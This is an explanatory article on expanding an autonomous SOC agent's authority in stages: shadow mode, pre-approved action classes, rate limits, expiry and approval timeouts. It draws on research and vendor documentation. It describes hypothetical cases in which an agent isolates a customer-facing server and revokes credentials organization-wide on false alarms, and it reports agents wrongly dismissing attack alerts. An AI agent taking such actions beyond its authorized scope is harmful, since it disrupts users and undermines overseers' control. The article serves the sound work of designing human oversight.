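# Giving an autonomous security agent authority to act in stages: shadow mode, pre-approved actions and approval timeouts

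## What response authority is and why it is granted in stages

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work begins with alerts, which detection software produces when activity matches a suspicious pattern. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent here is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses its own next step, runs a search or another tool, and reads the result until it reaches a conclusion. Many agents only investigate, but others can also intervene, for instance by cutting a laptop off from the network or disabling a user's account.

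Response authority is permission to change a live system without a new human decision. Organizations commonly expand an agent's authority in stages, and official advice favors this approach. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers all kinds of agents. CISA (2026), one of the two American partners, listed privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks when it announced the guidance. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the agencies concluded that organizations should deploy agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

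### From alert to containment

In a hypothetical case, an employee opens an attachment, and a detection rule matches the program that the attachment starts. The resulting alert joins a long queue. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many are benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment, as when an administrator runs an unusual script.

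A tier-1 analyst, the first person to look at an alert, either closes it or escalates it to more senior colleagues. To decide, the analyst checks who uses the laptop, what the program connected to and whether it ran anywhere else. An agent can take over this checking. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), for example, describes a workflow in which several LLMs query log sources and put an alert in context. The LLMs have some freedom to choose their next step within a defined pipeline.

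The investigation ends in a verdict on whether the alert is malicious or benign. If it is malicious, someone has to choose a containment, an action that limits the attack. Here, that could be isolating the laptop, or disabling the employee's account in case the attacker has the password. Then someone has to execute it. An organization can delegate the verdict, the choice of containment and the execution to an agent separately.

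Closing an alert changes no live system, so it doesn't strictly need response authority. It can still do harm, because a closed alert may get no further review. To measure how often agents wrongly close alerts, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company logs containing a multi-stage attack. They gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to five common agent designs, each of which had to find its own evidence. The designs dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as a reason to close the alert. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1% with the same underlying model. In AIDA, a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict, and another judges the dispute and demands stronger evidence for a dismissal.

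These results are more relevant to verdicts than to containment. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker listing directories or scanning a website for weaknesses, and that activity alone would rarely justify isolating a machine. Only two came from privilege escalation, where an intruder gains higher permissions.

### Acting wrongly and acting late

A wrongful action is one taken against legitimate activity. In April 2025, a new feature of Microsoft Entra ID, a service that manages sign-ins, locked out legitimate users at numerous organizations. The feature, which revokes credentials suspected of having leaked, had flagged them as high risk, and Microsoft blamed internal token logging errors, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. Some of the affected accounts had unique passwords, which made a leak implausible,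 according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. The feature was rule-based automation rather than an AI agent, but whenever a verdict leads straight to an action, one fault in the verdict can lock out users at many organizations at once.

A missed action is a failure to act on a real attack, and a late action can do the same damage. The British outsourcing company Capita had a high-priority alert within ten minutes of a malicious download on 22 March 2023, and some automated action followed at once. Its target for responding was one hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device, according to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. By then the attacker had been able to exploit Capita's systems, and the quarantine did not end the intrusion. Nearly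 one terabyte of data left the network on 29 and 30 March, and ransomware followed on 31 March. The ICO also found that the security operations centre was understaffed and had fallen well below its target response times for at least six months. Nobody can know whether isolating the device within an hour would have stopped the attack.

Tightening an agent's permissions reduces wrongful actions and leaves more attacks to wait for a person. Loosening them does the reverse. How much a mistaken verdict costs also depends on what the organization has connected to it. AIDA escalated 18.4% of its alerts, or about 230, and its reported recall implies that roughly a dozen of those were benign. A benign escalation takes up some of an analyst's time. If every escalation had automatically isolated a machine, the same dozen errors would have been wrongful actions. (The cost of acting compared with the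 cost of waiting comes up again when an approval request goes unanswered.)

### The four stages

When an organization installs an agent, it does not know how often the agent will make either error on the organization's systems. Each stage of authority exposes those systems to these errors a little more and provides a different kind of evidence about them.

| Stage | Who decides | Who executes | Evidence it can produce |
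|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Analysts. The agent also decides, but only in a log that they do not see | Analysts | How often the agent and the analysts decide alike on live alerts |
| Recommend-only mode | An analyst, who sees the agent's proposal | The analyst, or the agent once the analyst approves | Approvals, rejections and corrections, and the time they take |
| Acting within a pre-approved set | The agent for listed actions, analysts for the rest | The agent for listed actions | Results of real actions, including wrongful ones and reversals |
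| Acting broadly and reporting afterwards | The agent, with human review after the event | The agent | Results across many situations, as far as the review uncovers them |

The usual measure in shadow mode is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agent and the analyst made the same decision. This measure is limited because none of the agent's decisions takes effect. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit explicit with an "evaluation ladder". The paper surveys agents for IT operations, not security, but a wrong action can make an incident worse there too. The ladder starts with tests on stored data, then moves to replays of past incidents, trials in a sandbox, shadow mode and finally the canary, a trial of narrow, reversible actions on live systems. Under this scheme, a claim about an agent may not go beyond the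 highest rung tested. A high agreement rate can therefore support the claim that an agent makes the same decisions as analysts, but it cannot show that isolating a machine would have worked or would have done no damage.

In recommend-only mode, the analyst sees the agent's proposal and reasoning before deciding, so an approval is a less independent check than a match in shadow mode. Zhao and colleagues list this problem, "automation bias", among the ways such systems fail. A person accepts a fluent but uncertain diagnosis, and a very short review time is one sign of it.

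Recommend-only mode also needs a rule for requests that no one answers. An approval timeout is the time after which a preset default settles an unanswered request. The default can be to wait, which leaves the action undone, or to act, which carries it out. Defaulting to act amounts to response authority for that action, whatever the organization calls the stage, because the agent acts without a human decision.

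With a pre-approved set, people decide in advance which actions the agent may take without asking. Zhao and colleagues make this the highest of their five authority levels. They restrict it to reversible actions and require, among other safeguards, a check that each action had the intended effect and a switch that stops the agent. Their scale has no level at which the agent acts broadly and reports afterwards. Missed actions are hardest to find when an agent works that way, because an attack it dismissed leaves no action to review.

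An organization moves an agent from one stage to the next at a promotion gate, a stated condition that the agent must meet before its authority grows. The organization tests and grants authority separately for each action class, which is one kind of action on one kind of target under stated conditions, so it can promote an agent for some classes and not others. The pre-approved action set is a list of these classes. The security vendor e2e-assure calls this "autonomy per action class, not per agent". In its scheme, an agent adds background information to alerts on its own and usually quarantines a single workstation with a notification. Isolating a domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins for a whole Windows network, is a separate entry.

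Two research designs set similar limits. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the agent may take reversible containment measures once a second agent has validated them, but irreversible network changes always need a human. *SecODD* (2026) borrows an idea from self-driving cars, which is to state the conditions under which a machine may operate alone. It defines an agent's scope by asset, time window, data sensitivity and response, so one agent can isolate office laptops on its own, ask before it disables an account, and remain in shadow mode for any action on a production server.

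### Authority belongs to the deployment

Zhao and colleagues define a system's autonomy by the strongest behavior it performs without a new human decision, not by the model's size, its fluency or the number of cooperating agents. In their notation, any action $a_t$ that the agent takes next must belong to $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$, the set of actions permitted without a new human decision. Further evidence can make the agent more confident in its diagnosis, but only the people who write the policy and issue the permissions can enlarge the set.

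A better model does not automatically inherit its predecessor's permissions. Zhao and colleagues call promotion a reversible operational decision, and they would revoke it when the evidence, the agent's tools or its operating conditions change materially. One company's SOC can give a model considerable authority while another gives the same model none.

Their audit of 22 LLM-based systems found little testing of agents that act. Fourteen systems only advised, and six chose their own queries but changed nothing. None was tested in an arrangement where a human approves a specific action and the agent then executes it. The remaining two acted on their own within set limits. Nissist was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS was tested on interactive benchmarks. Neither was tested in a controlled production comparison that measured both recovery and harm.

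Zhao and colleagues observe that there is less evidence at higher levels of authority, because executing an action exposes production systems to the errors being tested for. Staging can keep this exposure small while evidence accumulates, but it cannot eliminate it. The only system for which they found controlled production results, Narya, predates LLM agents and takes preventive measures on virtual machines. Its fifteen-month comparison was feasible because its set of actions was narrow.

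### Where published security agents stand

Security research shows a similar reluctance on the defensive side. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 offensive systems, which look for and exploit weaknesses, with 35 defensive ones. The survey first appeared in October 2025, but these figures come from a revised version that includes papers from 2026. It sorted the systems into four levels by how much authority they were designed to have. Level 0 systems only recommend, and Level 1 systems assist a human operator. Level 2 systems execute parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from start to finish with little or no human intervention.

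Of the offensive systems, 39 (83.0%) were at Level 3, compared with five (14.3%) of the defensive ones. Ten defensive systems were at Level 2, fifteen at Level 1 and five at Level 0. Shahriar and colleagues also report that 85.7% of defensive systems keep an approval gate, but they count every system below Level 3 as having one, so this figure is simply the share of defensive systems below Level 3.

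The figures describe published systems rather than deployments, so they don't show what share of SOCs let an agent act. Even Level 3 doesn't have to involve containment. The survey's example of a defensive system at that level works on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Across the defensive literature, Shahriar and colleagues found 27 papers on detection and only six on response.

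They explain the gap mainly by acceptable risk. Offensive agents often run in sandboxes, while quarantining a computer in a working company can disrupt its business. They say in one passage that the human checkpoints do not reflect a lack of capability, but grant in another that technical differences play some part. A count of design choices cannot show how much each factor matters. The miss rates that Tsegai and colleagues measured suggest that limited capability is part of the reason, at least for common agent designs.

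*AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, cites a survey in which 91% of practitioners said they nevertheless plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

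## Defining the actions an agent may take without asking

An organization has to write down its action classes before it tries out an agent, because the classes determine what the trial must test. Suppose a company logs 1,000 cases in which its agent would have isolated a machine, and the agent was right about all 950 laptops but only 20 of the 50 servers. If the company had listed only "isolate machines", it would see 97% accuracy and let the agent isolate both laptops and servers without asking. Listing them as separate classes would reveal that accuracy on servers was only 40%, so the company would let the agent isolate laptops but still require it to ask about servers.

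If the company writes the list of pre-approved actions after the trial, it can fit the list to whatever the agent happened to get right. For example, if most of the agent's mistakes involved developers' laptops, the company can exclude those laptops, and the remaining record will look excellent even though nobody has tested the narrower list on new alerts.

Organizations were planning containment in advance long before AI agents existed. The second revision of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, from the American standards agency NIST, advised them to prepare a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident, since it is much easier to decide to disconnect a system when a procedure already exists. Its criteria include the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the effect on services and how long the measure should last. (A third revision, *Incident Response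 Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, has since appeared.) NIST was writing for human responders, who can fill gaps in a procedure with what they know about the company, so a procedure for an agent needs to spell out more of that knowledge.

### The parts of an entry

A complete entry in the pre-approved set lists the action, the target, the required evidence, the excluded assets, the permitted times, a rate limit, an automatic expiry, an undo procedure, an owner and a review date.

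Each action has to be defined as an exact operation, because "contain" can mean several. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, an administrator can contain a server by changing its security group, the set of rules for its network traffic. AWS's *Source containment* points out that this blocks only future traffic and leaves existing tracked connections open. An intruder who is already connected could therefore stay connected. Microsoft's security software, Defender, has both a "contain device" and an "isolate device" action. The first makes other machines block communication with the suspect machine, while the second makes the suspect machine cut itself off. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a post on the security blog trackr.live, gives the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop. Containing the laptop does nothing useful until it returns to a network with other protected machines,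 whereas isolating it works immediately.

The entry should also list the action's side effects. AWS warns that its automated procedure for containing a server can disrupt workloads and may change the settings of the group that adds and removes servers as demand varies.

The required evidence should be something that a separate program can check in the logs, such as two detections from different data sources within half an hour. If the entry requires only that "the laptop is compromised", the agent decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

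Excluded assets are machines or accounts that fit the target but that the business can't do without, even briefly. The SOC often doesn't know which these are. trackr.live recommends that the business draw up and sign the list. Datadog's *Respond to Threats*, the manual for a product that kills malicious processes on servers, divides the decision similarly. The security team chooses which threats justify an automatic response, and the DevOps team, which runs the applications, chooses which applications can withstand it. Microsoft advises customers against excluding any assets, because exclusions weaken its automatic defenses, but an exclusion may still be justified for a tablet in an operating theatre.

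Time windows, rate limits and expiry reduce the damage from a wrong verdict. The window keeps the agent from acting when a mistake would be most likely or do the most damage, the rate limit caps the number of mistakes, and the expiry caps how long each one lasts. NIST's examples of duration include an emergency workaround to be removed after four hours.

An undo procedure has to restore the previous state, so something must record that state first. According to AWS, its procedure for containing a user identity backs up the original configuration, has a mode that tries to restore it, and offers a dry run that previews the changes. Containment can also prevent the undo from working. According to trackr.live, Microsoft warns that a device behind a full VPN tunnel, which routes all its traffic through the company network, cannot reach Defender's cloud service once isolated. The release command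 would then not reach the device. Conversely, Microsoft cautions that a company's own automation may reverse a containment during an attack by re-enabling every active employee's account at regular intervals.

The owner is the person who answers for the entry and can withdraw it. The review date matters because an entry can go out of date even if nobody edits it, for instance when the company starts using a group of laptops to control machinery.

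Where the organization enforces these limits matters as much as what they are. Exclusions that exist only in the agent's written instructions depend on the LLM following them correctly every time, whereas an agent whose credentials don't allow it to isolate a server cannot do so even if it badly misreads the situation. In 2026, Microsoft previewed a control of the second kind for domain controllers and other critical systems. When installing Defender on a system, the customer specifies which remote response actions that system will accept, and Microsoft says that nobody can change the choice after deployment.

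### Scope as a set of combinations

*SecODD*, published in October 2026, turns its four limits on an agent's scope into a formula. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the classes of assets, $\mathcal{T}$ the time windows, $\mathcal{D}$ the levels of data sensitivity and $\mathcal{P}$ the possible responses. The authorized scope is then

$$ODD_{sec} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{P}$$

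ODD stands for "operational design domain", a term the paper takes from self-driving cars. The product on the right contains every combination of one asset class, one time window, one sensitivity level and one response. The scope is the set of those combinations that the organization authorizes. With two asset classes, two windows, two sensitivity levels and three responses, the organization has 24 combinations to allow or refuse.

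The paper's worked example is simpler than its definition because it lists permitted and forbidden values for each dimension separately. For example, it permits isolating a single machine and forbids revoking credentials across the whole organization. It permits action during normal supervised hours but not during maintenance, migration or a change freeze. Separate lists allow every combination of permitted values, so an organization that wants to treat laptops and test servers differently at night has to write out the combinations.

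SecODD has no separate dimensions for required evidence, rate limits or expiry. It brings in evidence through an additional rule, $\Phi$, which can extend the scope in specified circumstances. For example, a severe ransomware indicator together with a fresh attestation (recent proof of a system's condition) could temporarily let the agent isolate a production machine that is normally off limits. Loosening the rules here is risky because the ransomware indicator may be a false alarm.

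At any moment the agent is also in one of four control states:

- $s_0$, advisory: the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- $s_1$, reversible automated: the agent acts, and it must be possible to roll the action back within a set time.
- $s_2$, high-impact automated: the agent takes consequential actions that people authorized beforehand, and a review afterwards is mandatory.
- $s_3$, halt: the agent is suspended, and its authority shrinks to a minimum.

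Alarms, human overrides and failed update checks can move the agent from one state to another. For example, an agent that isolates machines without asking in the morning may only be able to propose isolation in the afternoon, because the information about planned changes is out of date.

SecODD applies this scheme to a hypothetical false alarm. An agent sees many files being renamed on a critical application server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service principal, the account that software uses to sign in. But the renaming was an approved bulk migration, and isolating the server disrupts a service that customers use.

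The paper's audit checks four things, and three of them pass. The logs were complete, a person could have intervened in time, and the rollback worked, but none of this prevented the disruption. The scope check fails because nobody had entered the migration window into the agent's scope. That failure is easier to see afterwards than at the time, when nothing in the scope indicated that a migration was under way. SecODD proposes dropping the agent to advisory mode whenever information about changes is missing, requiring two independent ransomware indicators, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset.

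Actions need separate entries, as an inconsistency in this case shows. SecODD treats the whole response as reversible, in state $s_1$, but its own example of a high-impact $s_2$ action is freezing a service principal on a critical workload. Grouping the three actions gave the most serious one the same permissions as the mildest.

In a second hypothetical, maintenance desynchronizes a company's clocks. One-time login codes depend on synchronized clocks, so many legitimate logins fail at once. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organization. The gaps SecODD identifies include the lack of a limit on how many accounts a single decision could affect. In a real case, the Entra ID lockout of April 2025, one fault affected many accounts.

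The passes and failures in SecODD come from applying its own rules to these two invented cases, and it includes no measurements from a deployed SOC. The cases show that the scheme can describe such mistakes, but not how many it would prevent.

### What customers already approve in advance

Many companies already pay a provider to monitor their systems for attacks and let it take some pre-approved actions without asking each time. AWS's *Contain* describes this arrangement for AWS Security Incident Response, a service in which AWS engineers help customers handle attacks. Bitdefender's *Pre-approved Actions* and Trend Micro's manuals describe similar services. In all three, the customer's settings determine the answers to some of the questions in a full entry, and the provider decides the others.

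| Service | What the customer fixes | What is left to the provider's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | How certain a compromise must be before containment without approval, by account or for the whole organization | What counts as "confirmed" or "highly likely" |
| Bitdefender | Which of twelve actions its staff may take, with a field for notes | Whether a file, address or account is malicious, and how often to act |
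| Trend Micro | Which tiers of action, and which machines by name | Whether the evidence justifies the action, and how often to act |

AWS offers three containment preferences. "Approval Required", the default, means that AWS asks about every case. "Contain Confirmed" lets AWS contain resources confirmed to be compromised, and "Contain Suspected" extends this to resources its engineers consider highly likely to be compromised. Before the service can act, the customer must also create the roles that give it permission. An account's preference overrides the organization's, so a company can be more careful with production systems by keeping them in their own account. However, an account could also be set to "Contain Suspected" while headquarters believes that everything needs approval.

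Bitdefender's list is specific about actions. It separates quarantining a file, which keeps a copy, from deleting it, and its option to block an IP address does not apply to servers. But the list also includes "response shell", which lets staff run commands on a machine to investigate or mitigate malicious activity. If a customer approves response shell, someone could use it to carry out many of the other actions, and many that are not on the list.

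Trend Micro's settings define targets in more detail. Customers can automatically approve actions for all machines except those they list, or only for those they list. If someone installs a new server and forgets to update the list, the first option allows automatic action on that server and the second does not. Customers can also automatically approve reconnecting an isolated machine, so the provider can undo an isolation as quickly as it imposed it. Trend Micro emails the customer after each automatically approved action.

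A few of Trend Micro's actions never need approval, including adding exceptions to its detection models. These actions don't act on a live system, but an exception that is too broad could hide a later attack, as a wrongly closed alert can.

These settings govern services in which human experts make the judgments. When Bitdefender's staff have permission to disable a user, an analyst can notice that the user is the finance director and that the quarter ends that day, and telephone first. The settings can be short because the staff fill in what each entry omits. An organization that gave an AI agent the same list would leave the verdict, the exclusions and the timing to a model whose judgment it had not yet tested.

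Settings for fully automatic responses tend to specify more. Datadog's customers turn on automatic response separately for each detection rule, and it is off by default for the built-in rules. Defender can now isolate a device automatically as part of "attack disruption", a feature that correlates signals across a company to stop attacks in progress. Microsoft says that the isolation, still in preview, is time-limited and covers only devices involved in the incident. According to trackr.live, it works only on end-user workstations. Microsoft sets the evidence requirement, a confidence level of at least 99%, by which it means the precision of its detectors. If that figure is accurate, up to one containment in a hundred would be wrongful. As trackr.live notes, the rate in any particular company also depends on what normally happens on its network.

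### Earlier forms of pre-approval

Defender had graded authority well before attack disruption. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five levels for dealing with malicious files. At the highest, Defender removes or quarantines them automatically, and at the lowest it runs no automated investigation. Of the three "semi" levels in between, one requires approval for every file, one only for files in core folders such as the Windows directory, and one for files outside temporary folders. The last two use the folder as a rough measure of how much damage a mistake could do.

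Microsoft originally required approval for every file by default. It made full automation the default for new customers in August 2020, and in February 2021 it began extending that default to existing customers who had opted in to preview features. Microsoft announced the second change in a blog post, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), citing better detection accuracy, a new undo option and improved infrastructure. The post also reported that fully automated organizations had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels of automation.

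That figure is weak evidence that automation was safe. Customers chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some difference would also appear if people failed to approve pending removals. The figure also covers only successful removals of malware, not legitimate files removed by mistake.

A setting's meaning can also change when a vendor adds a feature, as happened with the old levels. According to Microsoft's current instructions, attack disruption can act without manual approval on devices set to "semi". An administrator who once chose "require approval" for file removal may not realize that Defender can now cut the same device off from the network without asking. To exclude a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages.

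IT departments also pre-approve some routine changes. ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, calls these "standard changes", and staff can make them without fresh authorization. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026) describes a standard change as low-risk, repeatable and backed by a proven history of success. University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* requires a change to be submitted as a normal change before it can become standard. A board reviews the normal change, which includes a test plan, a plan for backing out and a time window. Staff who go beyond the approved steps can lose their right to make changes. Virginia Tech has a similar category and asks teams to define who may carry out each procedure and how to check that it worked.

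An agent's pre-approved set can borrow most of this, but a history of success is less informative for containment. If a patch has installed correctly 500 times, that is good evidence that it will install correctly again. A similar record for an isolation command shows that the command works, but whether the 500 laptops should have been isolated depends on the verdicts. The university's standard changes also have no customer impact, whereas isolating a laptop almost always affects the person using it.

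The closest precedent in security is the "low-regret" work of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Its 2018 paper, *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice*, recommended that organizations ask when to automate an action rather than whether to. It sorted actions by how much they would help and how much disruption they might cause. Blocking a suspicious address that nobody in the company has ever contacted may not help much, but it is very unlikely to hurt, so APL called such actions the best place to add automation. Actions that could cause serious disruption needed more investigation first if the threat was unconfirmed.

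Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, turned this into a procedure for lists of suspicious addresses, websites and files. Software first discards known false positives and anything already blocked. If an item is on a list of resources that the organization uses, an analyst reviews it. The software blocks any remaining item that nobody in the organization has ever accessed. In earlier pilot work, up to 99% of the items that were not false positives qualified for automatic blocking, though this figure does not measure how often the blocks were correct. Mistaken blocks do little harm because nobody in the organization has used the blocked items.

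Pre-approval made defense much faster in pilots reported by Johns Hopkins APL. *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reported that response time fell from about three days to less than three minutes in APL's one-year pilot with four American states. One state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day that source was first observed. In earlier pilots with critical infrastructure industries, APL said, response time dropped from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and some pre-approved responses took one second. The announcements give no rate of wrongful blocks, and the pilots automated fixed workflows years before LLM agents.

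Whether an action is low-regret can also depend on how many accounts it affects. APL's 2018 examples of well-accepted automation include locking an account after repeated login failures, which is usually a small inconvenience when it affects one account. In SecODD's clock-drift case, a similar signal led an agent to lock out an entire organization.

### Isolating a laptop, in full

Isolating an employee's laptop fails Frick's test, because somebody is using it. The entry can't make a mistake harmless, so it has to keep mistakes rare, few and short. A company might write it like this:

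| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate the laptop with its endpoint security software, keeping that software's own connection open |
| Target | Company laptops assigned to a single employee |
| Required evidence | Two independent detections within 30 minutes |
| Excluded assets | Laptops used by the SOC and on-call engineers; laptops on a full-tunnel VPN |
| Time windows | Any time except a change freeze; if the change calendar is unavailable, ask |
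| Rate limit | At most five isolations in any 60 minutes; after that, ask |
| Automatic expiry | Release after four hours unless a person extends the isolation |
| Undo procedure | The release command, or a recovery script if the laptop stops responding; staff rehearse both |
| Owner | Head of workplace IT |
| Review date | Three months after approval |

The evidence requirement reduces wrongful isolations mainly because the detections must be independent. If a company has 5,000 laptops and a detection fires wrongly on one laptop in a thousand each day, acting on that detection alone would cause five wrongful isolations a day. If a second detection has the same error rate and its errors are unrelated, both will fire wrongly on the same laptop about once in a million laptop-days, or once every 200 days across the company. But if both detections react to files being renamed quickly, a backup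 program could set off both. If the second fires in half of the cases where the first is wrong, the company is back to two or three wrongful isolations a day. Two rules that read the same log may amount to one piece of evidence even if they have different names, so the entry's owner should ask whether one innocent event could trigger both detections.

The rate limit and the expiry together cap how many laptops the agent can have isolated at once. With at most five isolations in any 60 minutes and release after four hours, the cap is 20, not counting laptops that a person has chosen to keep isolated. If the software counted by clock hour instead, the agent could isolate five laptops at 1:59 and five more at 2:00, and the cap would rise to 25.

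The same limit also restricts the agent during a real attack. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops within an hour, the agent isolates five and has to ask about the other 35. Reaching the limit should therefore alert someone immediately, because either an attack is spreading or a detection has broken. The approval timeout determines what the agent does if nobody answers.

A change freeze is a period when an organization forbids non-urgent changes to its systems, often because an interruption would be especially damaging, as in a retailer's busiest week. During a freeze, the agent must ask before isolating anything. This condition alone would not have prevented SecODD's migration error, because migrations take place outside freezes. The limit on targets would have prevented it, because the entry doesn't cover servers. A company that plans to move files on thousands of laptops should add that migration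 period to the forbidden windows too.

The four-hour expiry has a serious weakness, because an infected laptop goes back on the network if nobody reviews the case in time. A SOC as slow as Capita's would let the isolation lapse long before it reacted. The expiry suits an organization that can reliably review an isolation within four hours. The agent should notify a person when it isolates the laptop and again well before releasing it.

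The company should also count the four hours from when the isolation takes effect, and cancel any isolation order that the laptop hasn't received within, say, an hour. According to trackr.live, if a device is offline when Defender orders its automatic isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. An employee could open a laptop on Monday and lose the connection because of detections from Friday.

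The company can use the trial to check each line of the entry. It can count how often both detections fired and see whether the laptop was really under attack each time. It can test whether the agent detected the freeze, identified an excluded laptop and stopped after five. It can also rehearse the release on a laptop of each type.

If the entry were instead "contain compromised hosts", the agent in SecODD's migration case, having concluded that the application server is compromised, could isolate it. Isolating a server is a way of containing a host, so the agent would be acting within its authority even though it took down a service that customers use. If the migration continued on the next 30 servers, the agent could isolate those too, and none of the servers would be restored automatically.

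Defining an action vaguely, as "contain the host", also makes the results of the shadow-mode trial misleading. Suppose an analyst responds to an alert by blocking one suspicious address, and the agent would have isolated the whole machine. Both actions count as containing the host, so they are logged as agreement, even though only the analyst's choice lets the employee keep working.

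## Running an agent in shadow mode and comparing it with analysts

Once a company has written down its action classes, it can use shadow mode to test how well the agent would apply them. Hospitals test diagnostic software in much the same way and call it a silent trial. They have published more of these trials than SOCs have, so some of the best evidence on how such trials go wrong comes from medicine. Even in medicine, no formal guidelines exist for running them, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

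### Setting up the trial

The agent needs credentials that let it read logs but not change anything. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a university SOC that can call only a fixed set of read-only functions. An investigation that goes wrong wastes some time but does not change the SOC's systems.

Some products, such as Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, need permission to manage alerts. Microsoft's agent assigns each alert to itself, tags the incident, adds an explanation of its verdict and closes whatever it classifies as a false alarm. A company that used it this way would not be running a shadow trial, because the analysts would see the agent's verdicts and might never look at the alerts it had closed.

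To let the agent propose containment, the company can give it an imitation "isolate" command that only logs the request, and end the investigation when the agent uses it. If the command reported success instead, the agent would continue as though the laptop were offline. If it reported failure, the agent might try another action that it wouldn't need in real use.

Next, the company keeps the model, prompt and tools unchanged for the whole trial. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists changes to any of these, or to an agent's memory, among the reasons earlier evidence may no longer justify the agent's authority. Memory is easy to overlook because an agent that saves notes on past cases may decide differently in week six than in week one, even if nobody has touched its settings. The company can freeze the notes or record their state with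 each decision. If someone corrects a fault during the trial, the count starts again.

The agent and the analyst should also decide with the same information. This is hard to arrange because an agent can start within seconds, whereas an analyst may reach the alert after more logs have arrived. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports triage times at the security company Sophos that mostly fall between 1 and 16 minutes. One solution is to run the agent twice, when the alert arrives and again when the analyst opens it. The first run shows what the agent would do in real use, and the second gives a fair comparison with the analyst. The agent must not be able to read the analyst's notes on the alert, or it may copy the analyst's answer.

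Each decision goes into a log that nobody can edit afterwards. *AIMM* (2025), which describes a system for detecting stock market manipulation, gives a simple model for this. The system records each prediction with its time, the model version and an identifier for the run, and its developers match the predictions to the true answers when these become available. For one alert in a SOC, the paired entries might look like this:

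| | Agent | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Malicious | Malicious |
| Action | Isolate the machine | Block an address |
| Target | Laptop 2214 | One outside web address |
| Time of decision | 10:02 | 10:14 |
| Information used | Two detections | Two detections and a phone call to the employee |

The log should include investigations that crashed or ran out of time. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical article, recommends that silent trials measure delays, missing data and how often a model is given patients it can't handle. If a SOC leaves out the alerts its agent failed to finish, the agent will look better than it is, since those alerts are probably harder.

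Analysts must not see the agent's output before they decide. The agent shouldn't reorder their queue either, because an analyst may treat an alert at the top as more suspicious. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests how much exposure can matter. The researchers worked eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with an agent. Manual work averaged about 16 minutes on the four tickets they did by hand first, and just over ten minutes on the four where the agent went first. The tickets differed and there were only eight, but the researchers attribute the shorter time to already knowing the evidence from the agent's investigation. An analyst who starts from the agent's evidence may also pick up its mistakes.

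An agreement rate is hard to interpret if analysts aren't blinded to the agent's verdict. The software company Elastic reports in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that the AI verdict in its own SOC now matches the analyst's reason for closing the case 92% of the time, up from 60%. But its analysts can read the verdict first and accept it with one click, and one of the agents has instructions to treat analysts' past closures as the truth. Some of the agreement may therefore come from analysts and agents copying each other.

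When the trial ends, someone pairs the agent's decisions with the analysts' and groups alerts from the same incident. One intrusion can set off 30 alerts, and an agent that dismisses 29 of them but isolates the affected laptop in response to the last one has still caught the intrusion, though perhaps late. At Sophos, an automated system sometimes closed alerts by mistake, but Turcotte and colleagues found that in all but two cases over six months, the same security event had produced other alerts that the system classified correctly.

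Senior analysts who took no part in the original decisions then judge every disagreement. They see the evidence and the two decisions, marked only A and B. Both decisions should be in the same short format, since a page of fluent reasoning would reveal which one came from the agent. The judges can use evidence that emerged later. But they should record separately whether each decision was correct and whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, because a clean laptop can look exactly like a compromised one.

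They should also judge a sample of the cases where the agent and the analyst agreed, because otherwise the trial won't reveal attacks that both missed. A simple random sample would consist mainly of the most common alerts. Sophos checks its system with a sample in which every category of alert has an equal share. A company that copies this method has to weight each category's results by how common the category is to calculate an overall rate.

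### Replaying past cases

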